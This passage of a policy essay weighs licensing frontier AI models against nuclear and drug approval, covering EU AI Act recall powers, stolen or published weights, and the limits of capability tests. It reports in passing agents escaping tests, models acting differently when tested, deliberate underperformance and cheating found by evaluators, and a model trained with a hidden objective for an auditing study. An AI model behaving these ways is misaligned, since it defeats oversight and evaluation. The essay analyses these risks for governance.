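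Even Pistillo's broad reading would exclude testing before internal release. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* summarizes him as arguing that the Act starts to apply once a company releases a system, internally or externally, or once people in the EU use its output. If OpenAI's research model was only being tested and staff were not yet using it for their work, the Act might not have covered it on either reading.

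The Commission takes a broad view of its powers. It told Soares in September that providers' safety duties for a model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". In October, according to AFP, the EU still insisted that the law was powerful enough, despite doubts reported by Euronews about models that escape during testing.

The Commission's answer about training works for a model the company later sells, because the company has to assess the risks of developing it. That answer does not show that the duties apply to a model the company never intends to sell. Pistillo also warns against confusing these two questions. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office's powers reach while a company is still testing a model, because the Act is product legislation and relies on concepts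 such as "placing on the market". Only a court can settle the matter, and only after the Commission acts against such a model and the company sues.

Even if the Commission won that argument, it could not sensibly withdraw or recall an internal model, because the model never entered the market and no customer has it. It would instead have to request safeguards after an evaluation or order an interim measure. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators might require a company to restrict a model's internet access until it has fixed its safety problems. With agents that have already broken out of one test, such a restriction would be more useful than a ban on sales.

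### A model on the company's own servers

Withdrawing a model works best when customers reach it over the internet and the company keeps the only copy. The company can then block access within hours, including for attackers who depended on the model. Anthropic's shutdown of its Fable and Mythos models in June, after the American export restrictions, shows that a company can do this quickly when it has to.

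But the Commission's authority covers only the EU market, so the company could keep serving the rest of the world. Suppose again that there is a 1% chance each week that someone uses the model to start an epidemic, and that a quarter of its users are in the EU. If potential attackers are spread around the world like other users, blocking the model in the EU lowers the weekly chance to 0.75%. Over a year, the chance of an epidemic falls from about 41% to about 32%. The real reduction would be smaller, because an attacker in Paris could hide their location with a VPN.

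A company might withdraw the model everywhere, particularly if the AI Office had found a danger that other governments would also take seriously. But the Commission could not force it to just by closing the European market.

The company could also replace the withdrawn model with a very similar one. Pandit points out that providers can say they have fixed the problem, or that they have shut down one model and now use another. To prevent this, the Commission's request would have to describe the dangerous ability and cover later versions that share it. The Commission would also need to know which models Europeans can use. Cornelißen reports that in September the Commission would not say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU.

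Some customers run a provider's model on their own computers, and the Commission's guidelines count this as one way of placing a model on the market. To stop the use of those copies, the provider would have to switch them off remotely or ask the customers to delete them. A contract may oblige a customer such as a bank to cooperate, but it will not stop a customer who wants to misuse the model.

### Published weights

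A withdrawal request can make a company take down its own download page and stop publishing improved versions. It may also lead websites that host copies to remove them. This makes the model harder for a casual user to find and may slow down people who would adapt it for harmful purposes.

A recall does not delete the copies of a model that people already have. If 1,000 people have the weights and a recall persuades 99% of them to delete their copies, ten people can still upload the model again. The people who ignore a recall are also more likely to be the ones the Commission is worried about.

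For open-weight models, the Commission has to act before publication, and the interim measure is its best tool. The order could let the company sell access from its own servers while requiring it to keep the weights private until the AI Office had finished an evaluation. The company would lose little if the model turned out to be safe, because it could publish the weights a few weeks later.

### Stolen weights

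A recall does even less if the model has been stolen, because the thief is not the provider and will not comply with the Commission's orders. Withdrawing the original would deprive the company's customers of the model while the thief kept a working copy, possibly without the safeguards.

The Commission can help only before the weights are stolen, by making the company protect them better. Security is one of the duties in Article 55, which a request to comply does not cover. The Commission would first have to evaluate the company's security, which it can do because its access may include the infrastructure that hosts the model. If the weaknesses were obvious enough to suggest a breach of that duty, it could order an urgent measure instead. Either way, it could then require the company to move the weights to a more secure system or limit the number of employees who can copy them. After a theft,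 the remaining work is for the police and intelligence services.

### A model run only in the United States

The AI Act covers foreign providers, but its rules on general-purpose models probably do not apply to an American company that never offers a model in Europe and runs it only on American computers for American staff.

Pistillo identifies one way the Act might reach an internal system outside the EU. Article 2(1)(c) covers AI systems in other countries if their output is used in the EU. If a company in California uses an internal system to design experiments and sends the results to colleagues in Paris, the Act might apply. But the provision refers to AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models, and a company could avoid it by not sharing the results with its EU offices.

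Even if the Act did apply, the Commission would depend on the company's cooperation. It has no authority to enter a data center in Texas or switch off a computer there. It could impose a fine and collect it from the company's property in Europe, but American courts do not generally enforce other governments' fines. A large company with European customers would have reason to cooperate anyway, to protect the rest of its business. A new laboratory with no European revenue would have much less to lose.

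Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office can "ultimately restrict or recall dangerous models placed on the EU market". An American model that escaped human control or helped someone make a pathogen could harm Europeans without having been on that market. To stop it in time, the EU would need help from the American government, which could order its developer to shut it down.

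## How nuclear plants and medicines are approved

A company may not run a nuclear reactor or sell a new medicine without approval, and the authority can still inspect, stop and punish the company afterwards. Authorities have judged the safety of nuclear plants and medicines for more than sixty years, which is the kind of judgment that opponents of licensing doubt any authority could make about AI models.

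### Permission to build and permission to operate

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes two routes. Under the older one, a company needs a permit to build the plant and later a separate licence to operate it. Since 1989, companies have also been able to apply for a combined licence, but they can't run the finished plant until the NRC verifies that the plant has passed a list of inspections and tests.

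The main document in an application is the safety analysis report. It describes the design and the site, analyzes hypothetical accidents, and explains which features of the plant would prevent them or limit the damage. NRC staff first check that the application is complete enough to review. They then compare it with the regulations, including those on earthquakes, the surrounding population, emergency plans and the company's technical competence. Traditionally, an independent committee of reactor experts also reviewed every application, and the NRC held a public hearing before issuing a construction permit.

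When the NRC certifies a reactor design, it relies mainly on information from the applicant. The applicant does most of the analysis and testing, as AI companies do under the Code of Practice, but it has to wait for certification until the NRC's staff are satisfied.

In the EU, national authorities license nuclear plants. A directive revised in 2014 requires each country with nuclear installations to have an independent regulator and a licensing system. Operators must reassess the safety of their plants at least every ten years, and the countries review one another's work on a common safety topic at least every six years.

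### Estimating the chance of a meltdown

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to measure how often a particular plant would have one, so they calculate it using a method called probabilistic risk assessment. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimate how often each would happen. They then work out which combinations of further failures would damage the reactor core and add up the probabilities.

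Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply once every 20 years. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all its power with a frequency of

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00002 per year,

or once in 50,000 years. Now suppose that one power cut in 200 comes with a flood that ruins both generators. The frequency rises to about 0.00027, or once in 3,700 years, although each generator is as reliable as before on a dry day. Analysts therefore look especially hard for problems that could disable several parts of a plant at once.

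The NRC's benchmark for such results is that core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. It derives from two broader goals, which Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) describe in an NRC report, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death, and running a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the local risk of dying from cancer. Core damage is much less serious than a public disaster because the containment building may still hold the radioactive material in. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, but little radioactivity escaped.

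A plant that meets the benchmark must still comply with the regulations to get a licence. These require safety margins and several independent layers of protection, partly because the calculated numbers are so uncertain.

Siu and colleagues acknowledge how uncertain their risk estimates are. In the models, the frequency of core damage at American plants averages around 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year. For about 100 reactors, that means a 0.5% chance of an accident somewhere in the country each year, or 5% over a decade. But the United States had already had one such accident in about 3,840 reactor-years, which suggests a rate of about 3 in 10,000, six times the models' average. Estimates based on accidents worldwide range from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 1,000.

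Siu and colleagues at the NRC prefer the models to accident counts, because the counts group 1970s Soviet reactors with modern American ones and ignore the problems engineers have fixed since. This objection is fair, but they also report that the uncertainty range for a single plant usually spans a factor of ten or more, and that this range leaves out accidents nobody thought to model. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged the cables that controlled its safety systems. The leading risk study of the time analyzed the fire only briefly, and analysts developed detailed fire models afterwards.

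### Inspectors and orders to shut down

After a plant opens, the NRC normally assigns it at least two resident inspectors, who work on site every day and can enter the control room without warning. The NRC can therefore learn about problems that the company hasn't noticed or reported.

The NRC can fine a company, change the conditions of its licence or order its plant to shut down. It ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down in 1987, after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the NRC took 73 escalated enforcement actions, its category for more serious cases, in 2024 and 71 in 2025.

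Officials who have the power to stop a plant may not use it in time. In late 2001, NRC staff suspected cracks in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year. The owner wanted to wait for a planned refueling stop, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid. Only a steel lining about a centimeter thick held back the reactor's high-pressure water.

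The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner financial harm had strongly influenced the delay. The NRC fined the owner $5.45 million in 2005, its largest fine up to then. Siu and colleagues add that after a government audit of the case, the NRC introduced a procedure requiring staff to document how they reach such decisions.

### What approval costs, and the attempt to speed it up

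NuScale, an American company, applied at the end of 2016 for approval of a small modular reactor, a design that factories could build in standard units. According to World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*, the company said it had spent more than $500 million and two million working hours preparing the application. It ran to 12,000 pages, and NuScale supplied over two million more pages in support. The NRC finished its technical review in August 2020, within the planned 42 months, but formal certification came only in January 2023, six years after the application (Fortune, 2023). Even then, nobody could build a plant with the design without a licence for a particular site.

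TerraPower got approval faster. It applied in March 2024 for a permit to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, and the NRC (2026) approved the permit two years later. Madison (2026) reports in *Full Speed Ahead* that the safety review took 18 months, nine fewer than planned. Jeremy Bowen, an NRC official, said the biggest difficulty was that the technology was new to the staff, who needed training before they knew what to ask. The company says its staff worked more than a million hours on the application for the construction permit. It still needs an operating licence, for which the NRC will want much more detail about how the parts work together and what operators would do in an emergency.

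The US government wants approvals to be quicker still. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 told the NRC to license reactors more efficiently, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to rewrite its rules. White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) sets out fixed deadlines, including 18 months for applications to build and operate a reactor. By May 2026 the NRC (2026) had completed 5 of 27 planned rules. Among the changes so far:

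- A new licensing route, complete since March 2026, fits any type of reactor, so developers of unusual designs no longer need exemptions from rules written for water-cooled ones. The NRC hopes it will halve the cost of applying, Nuclear Engineering International reports.
- Disputed hearings, which often took years, should now take about a year, or six months in the simplest cases. They will start while the staff are still reviewing the application, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).
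- The independent committee will concentrate on new designs and important safety questions, under a rule described in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

In July the NRC (2026) also proposed rewriting most of its rules on licensing, oversight and siting. A companion proposal would drop the principle that radiation exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable" but keep the existing dose limits (NRC, 2026).

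Some of this looks like good management, such as running a hearing alongside a technical review, which saves months without lowering any standard. Political control is a bigger worry. Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, thinks Trump's orders compromised the NRC's independence, partly because the agency must now submit regulatory changes to the White House for approval. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, rejects this and says the NRC will take longer than 18 months if safety requires it. The first real test of that promise will come when an application is still unfinished or worrying at the deadline.

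### Why nuclear law limits what operators pay

In the United States, a company must get its nuclear plant approved, but it pays for an accident only up to a limit. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator must carry insurance, currently $500 million for each large plant. If an accident costs more, all the country's reactor operators contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide how to deal with losses above that. In 2024 it extended the system until 2065.

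Congress introduced the limit because insurers would not cover the largest accidents and companies would not build reactors without cover. In return, victims of a serious accident do not have to prove that the operator was at fault. Several EU countries, including France and Spain, belong to the Paris Convention, which similarly makes the operator liable without fault. It lets each country cap that liability at €700 million or more, though Germany sets no limit.

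The American nuclear liability system would cover 8% of the cost of a $200 billion accident. Nuclear law in effect shields operators from paying for most of the damage from the worst accidents, and relies on licences and inspections to prevent them.

The shared fund does give each operator a reason to care how carefully its competitors work, because it could have to pay up to about $166 million per reactor for someone else's accident. After Three Mile Island, American operators set up an institute that inspects its members' plants and compares their performance.

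Removing the limit on liability might not have helped much. Japan made nuclear operators liable without limit, yet the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) left its Fukushima Daiichi plant poorly protected against a large tsunami. By 2016 the government estimated that the 2011 disaster would cost ¥21.5 trillion, or nearly $200 billion. TEPCO could not have paid that, and the state had to support it financially.

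### Fukushima and the record of nuclear licensing

Japan had licensed Fukushima Daiichi too. Its operator, TEPCO, had prepared the plant for a tsunami of about 6 meters. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. Waves of around 14 meters then flooded most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, which reported in July 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was man-made and resulted from "collusion" between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found regulatory capture. The nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The agency and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami above the level of the site could cut off all power, but the agency did not make TEPCO act. In the early 1990s, when officials were considering whether plants needed protection against a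 long blackout, they asked the power companies to supply reasons why the plants did not need it.

The commission's findings are strong evidence that a licence can give false assurance for decades. They don't prove that licensing is useless, because Japan could have had a regulator independent of the ministry, and it created one in 2012. A company's own caution mattered as well. The Onagawa plant, run by a different company, was closer to the earthquake and met waves of similar height, but its builders had put it on higher ground, and it shut down safely.

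The accidents that licensing has prevented are harder to count. No member of the public is known to have died of radiation from an accident at an American commercial reactor. Siu and colleagues report that the estimated chance of core damage somewhere in the country fell from about 1% a year in the mid-1990s to 0.5% in the mid-2010s. Part of that fall reflects better modeling, but part came from changes to the plants, some of which the risk assessments had prompted.

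Strict rules can also cause deaths if they lead a country to burn more coal. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that air pollution from the power stations that replaced Germany's closed reactors killed about 1,100 people a year. Germany closed those reactors by political choice, not because they failed a safety review, but a plant that never opens because licensing takes too long has the same effect on air pollution. Nobody knows how much of the high cost of American reactors comes from licensing and how much from poor construction management.

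### How a medicine reaches the market

A drug company first tests a substance in the laboratory and on animals, mainly to find out whether it is too poisonous to give to people. It then needs permission to start human trials, which usually have three phases. The success rates in the table come from the biotechnology trade group BIO and its partners, who followed drug programs from 2011 to 2020.

| Stage | Typical number of people | What researchers want to know | Share that succeed |
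|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Which doses people can tolerate | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Whether the drug seems to work | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Whether the benefits outweigh the harms | 58% |
| Official review | none | Whether the evidence is good enough | 91% |

Multiplying the four rates gives 7.9%, so about one in thirteen drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. Most fail during the trials, which companies run largely because they know the authority will ask for the results. The authority refuses relatively few drugs after that, so a count of official refusals would badly understate the effect of the approval requirement.

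In the EU, companies must seek approval for many new medicines, including those for cancer, diabetes and HIV, through a central procedure. The company applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), where a committee of experts from the member states has 210 days to assess the evidence. That limit excludes the time the company takes to answer the committee's questions, so the whole process often takes more than a year. The European Commission then has 67 days to make the final decision, which applies throughout the EU. In 2023 the Commission proposed shortening these periods to 180 and 46 days as part of a reform of medicines law. Negotiators from the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on the reform on 11 December 2025, but the existing timetable applies until the new law takes effect.

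If patients urgently need a medicine, the Commission can grant conditional approval on less complete evidence. The approval lasts one year at a time, and the company must finish the missing studies. The EU used this route for its first Covid-19 vaccines. In 2016 it also approved Lartruvo this way, as a treatment for a rare group of cancers, after a small trial suggested that patients lived longer. As a condition of approval, the company had to complete a larger trial, which found no such benefit in 2019. The medicine lost its approval that year. By then, patients had spent more than two years taking a drug that did not help them.

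### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Drug regulation owes much of its present form to thalidomide, a sedative that the German company Grünenthal began selling in 1957. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Many were born with missing or shortened limbs, and a large share died soon after birth. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in West Germany in November 1961, after doctors had linked it to the birth defects.

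The American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. The law required companies to show that a drug was safe, but they could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the evidence incomplete, and each time Merrell had to resubmit the application. The United States therefore had a veto system, like the one senators discussed for AI in September 2026, and it kept thalidomide off the market because Kelsey kept objecting.

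Kelsey was at first worried about nerve damage in adults, not birth defects. An authority can thus prevent a harm it has not foreseen if it rejects weak evidence and the danger becomes known while it waits. In this case, the danger became known because children in other countries had already been harmed.

Even so, Merrell had given millions of tablets to American doctors for supposed trials, and the FDA counted 17 affected births in the country. West Germany had around 5,000, with less than a third of the population. At West Germany's rate, the United States would have had more than 15,000.

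In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Companies now needed the FDA's explicit approval before selling a drug, and had to prove through well-controlled studies that it was effective as well as safe. The efficacy requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been campaigning against overpriced and useless drugs for years, and the thalidomide scandal gave his bill the support it had lacked.

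The new standard also applied to drugs approved since 1938 under the weaker law. By 1984 the FDA had re-examined 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, almost a third, ineffective. Europe adopted its first common rules on medicines in 1965.

### What a trial of 3,000 people can miss

Approval cannot catch every dangerous drug, because some harms are too rare to appear in a trial. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 10,000. In a trial of 3,000 people, the chance of seeing even one such death is

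1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

The company and the authority would probably both consider the drug safe. If a million people then took it, about 100 would die.

Monitoring after approval is supposed to detect such cases. In the EU, companies must report suspected serious side effects within 15 days, send regular safety reviews to the authorities and follow a plan for managing known risks. The EMA looks for patterns in a database of these reports, and the Commission can change, suspend or withdraw an approval.

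One severe case is Vioxx, a painkiller from the American company Merck, which the FDA approved in 1999. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among those taking an older painkiller, but Merck argued that the older drug might protect the heart. The FDA added a warning to the label in 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide in September 2004, after another trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

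The FDA saw a warning sign four years before Merck withdrew Vioxx, but it had little power to make Merck run the study that would have confirmed or ruled out the danger. Congress gave it that power in 2007. Merck paid $4.85 billion to settle most of the patients' lawsuits, while Vioxx sales were about $2.5 billion in 2003 alone.

Disasters on the scale of Vioxx are uncommon. In 2017, Nicholas Downing and colleagues studied 222 new medicines that the FDA had approved between 2001 and 2010. Companies had withdrawn three for safety reasons, but about a third of the 222 had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a prominent new warning or an official safety notice. These problems typically took about four years to come to light.

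### The lives that delay costs

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known criticism of the 1962 law. He found that the number of new drugs introduced each year in the United States fell by more than half after the law passed, and saw little sign that their average quality had improved. He estimated that the law harmed patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on all their medicines would. In the same year the pharmacologist William Wardell documented a "drug lag", in which British patients got many useful drugs years before Americans did.

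Later researchers disputed how much of the decline the law caused. Drug companies may have run out of easy discoveries around the same time, and the number of new drugs also fell in countries that had not changed their laws. But it fell further in the United States than in Britain, so the law probably caused a good part of the decline. Peltzman's figures also gave little weight to very rare disasters like thalidomide, which may not appear in a decade of data.

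A better test came in 1992, when drug companies began paying fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and the FDA promised to meet deadlines in return. Review times fell by more than half over the following years. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to medicines had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even assuming that every withdrawn drug from this period had reached the market only because of the faster reviews, they estimated that at most 56,000 years of life were lost. By these estimates, the old reviews had been too slow and hiring more staff was well worth the money.

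The deadlines may have done some harm. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were several times as likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and withdrawals are so rare that a few cases can change the result. Still, reviewers running out of time could plausibly ask fewer questions. The NRC's staff will face similar pressure from their 18-month deadline.

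### Fines and the threat of losing approval

EU medicines law backs up approval with fines. Under Regulation 658/2007, as amended in 2012, the Commission can fine a company that holds an EU approval up to 5% of its EU turnover if the company intentionally or negligently breaches its obligations. If the breach continues, the Commission can add daily penalties of up to 2.5% of the company's average daily EU turnover.

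The EMA began the first investigation under these rules in 2012, after British inspectors found that the Swiss company Roche had failed to assess about 80,000 reports from an American program for its patients. The reports mentioned about 15,000 deaths. Many of these patients were already very ill, and because Roche had not assessed the reports, nobody knew whether the medicines had contributed. All of the products had passed an official review, but this did not help anyone notice a problem that appeared later.

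The 5% cap in medicines law applies only to EU turnover, while the AI Act's 3% cap applies to worldwide turnover. The company in the earlier example, which earns a quarter of its €30 billion turnover in the EU, would pay at most €375 million under medicines law and €900 million under the AI Act. The medicines cap is higher only for a company that earns more than 60% of its turnover in the EU.

Lower fines are enough in medicines law because a company that loses its approval also loses all EU sales of the drug. Nuclear fines are small for the same reason. The NRC can fine a company a few hundred thousand dollars a day for a violation, while a large idle reactor can cost its owner a million dollars a day or more in lost electricity sales.

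## Whether AI models could be judged in the same way

An authority that approves a reactor or a medicine knows roughly how the product could fail, how much risk is acceptable, how to test the product and exactly what it is approving. A licensing authority for AI would need to know the same things about a model. It could get some of this information about the risk that a model helps someone make a pathogen, but very little about the risk of losing control of a model.

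### Reactors, medicines and models

| What the authority needs | Reactor | Medicine | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known way of failing | The core overheats and melts | The drug injures patients or does not work | Fairly clear for pathogens and hacking, unclear for loss of control |
| A measurable safety threshold | Core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation | Benefits that outweigh the harms in trials | Levels of ability that each company defines for itself |
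| A test that represents real use | Tests of parts, and calculations for whole accidents | Trials on patients | Simulated attacks and practice tasks |
| A fixed product | A design that changes slowly, under supervision | One molecule, made the same way each time | A model that its developer updates and users connect to other software |

Like the worst reactor accidents, the worst AI accidents would harm people who have nothing to do with the company responsible, and they are too rare for a trial to measure the risk. An authority would have to calculate it, as nuclear engineers do. But the engineers start from measured failure rates for parts such as pumps and generators. For an engineered pandemic, an authority might multiply the number of people who would try to cause one with the model, the share who would get past its safeguards, and the chance that its help would make such a person succeed.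 Nobody has good measurements of any of these. If the highest plausible value of each is ten times the lowest, the highest plausible estimate of the risk is 1,000 times the lowest, for example 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 100,000.

AI models resemble medicines because people have to run experiments to learn their effects, which nobody can work out from the design alone. A chemist often can't tell from a molecule's structure whether it will damage the liver. Even developers often find it difficult to predict which abilities a new model will have, according to the International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*.

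Other features of AI have no good parallel in either field. Some users will spend months looking for a way around a model's safeguards, whereas patients rarely try to turn their medicine into a weapon. A model can also become more capable after approval. If users connect it to laboratory software or let it work on a problem for several days, it may complete tasks it failed in testing.

### What dangerous-capability tests can rule out

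The closest thing to a drug trial is a threat simulation, described in a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies. Testers ask beginners to simulate the main steps in a biological attack. Some can use the model and others can't, and the testers measure how much the model raises the success rate.

Such trials need many volunteers. Suppose 5% of beginners succeed without the model and 15% succeed with it. With 20 people in each group, testers would expect one success without the model and three with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The simulation may also take weeks of laboratory work, by which time the company may have a newer model.

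Most tests are therefore cheaper and less realistic, such as exam questions or short tasks on a computer. Scores on these tests are becoming easier to forecast. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple formula can predict results on several popular benchmarks from the training budget. An authority could use such forecasts to prepare for a model before training ends. But the International AI Safety Report warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice.

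These tests are best at ruling out danger in weak models. A model that can't answer basic questions about growing a virus probably can't guide a beginner through the whole process. That argument no longer works for the strongest models. According to the International AI Safety Report, quoted by Machine Herald (2026), several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to beginners trying to make biological weapons. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that in December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk.

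Once a developer can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, an authority has to judge the safeguards instead. That is harder, because a single way around them may make them useless. The authority could still approve the model for use on the developer's servers, but it would have much less reason to let the developer publish the weights.

### Why passing is weaker evidence than failing

If beginners succeed with the model and fail without it, the test shows that the model can help. If nobody succeeds, the model may be harmless, but the volunteers may also have given up sooner than a determined attacker would, or the testers may have used the model badly. The model may also have behaved differently because it was being tested. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can now distinguish tests from real use and change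 their behavior in response.

The example from the case for licensing shows how large the difference can be. In that example, a model has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous and the test never raises a false alarm, so a model that fails is certainly dangerous. Passing lowers the chance of danger only to about 0.25% if the test catches half of dangerous models, and to about 0.05% if it catches nine in ten.

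An authority therefore needs to know what share of dangerous models a test catches. Drug regulators can compare old trial results with the injuries that doctors reported later, but AI evaluators have no series of past catastrophes to compare with their results. They can instead give testers a deliberately flawed model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. One model and four teams are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but licensing authorities could repeat such exercises to measure how good their testers are.

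Evaluators can also collect evidence that a pass is genuine. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, an AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" gave METR more confidence in the results. Such evidence makes a pass more convincing, but some of it rests on the company's word. An authority with legal powers could check the company's answers and punish false ones.

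### Safety cases

Nuclear regulators can't reproduce some accidents, so they review a detailed argument about the whole plant. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes something similar for AI. Developers should be required to have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The paper's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating rules and incident investigations.

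OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. So one of the companies that would have to apply for a licence doubts that its application could yet meet nuclear standards. This is a good reason not to copy nuclear licensing in detail, but a weaker reason not to require the best argument a company can make. An authority might learn a lot from seeing where that argument fails.

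Outside experts can already tell a weak argument from a stronger one. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the relevant section and concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. Anthropic published another report in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

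A licensing authority could have sent the February report back and asked for a better one, much as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. METR could only publish its criticism. But METR's August verdict shows how much still depends on judgment, since experts with unusually good access could not be certain whether a model had crossed a threshold set by its own developer.

### What outside evaluators get to see

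Evaluators gained much better access in autumn 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to its own employees'. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should understand how evaluations can go wrong.

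A month later OpenAI announced a first round of similar arrangements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Each assessor works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

Even when evaluators have good access, other people may be unable to check their work. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the report, Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could share its overall conclusions freely, but said that much of the withheld evidence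 had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's choice between them. A public authority could see the full evidence under a duty of secrecy, and a court could review the authority's decision.

The companies also gave these evaluators access voluntarily and could withdraw it. A licensing law could make similar access a condition of approval.

### Limits based on a measured threshold

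A law also has to specify which models need approval. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* from April 2025 uses two levels of dangerous ability. OpenAI does not release a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

A company can revise its own thresholds. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026, as its models reached the Critical level for hacking, and began preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause suggests OpenAI took the old level seriously. Still, a public authority could stop companies from relaxing a threshold just when it starts to cost them money.

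In late November, OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide limits, with developers required to show that their safeguards were adequate before exceeding each one (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI left open where the first limit should be and how a company would pass the check.

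OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as one of the measures. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. It is 2 if the model gives each correct next word a probability of one half, and 4 if it gives each a probability of one quarter. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss, which is lower when the model predicts better.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures on 4 December in a reply titled *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He considers loss a useful research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. Loss misses the abilities that a model gains from reinforcement learning, companies can easily game it, and limiting it would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's older models illustrate the first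 problem. The table gives these figures as reported by the Chinese blogger 极客慢生活 (2026) in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*. Its last column is an index of general ability that Anthropic uses internally.

| Model | Loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

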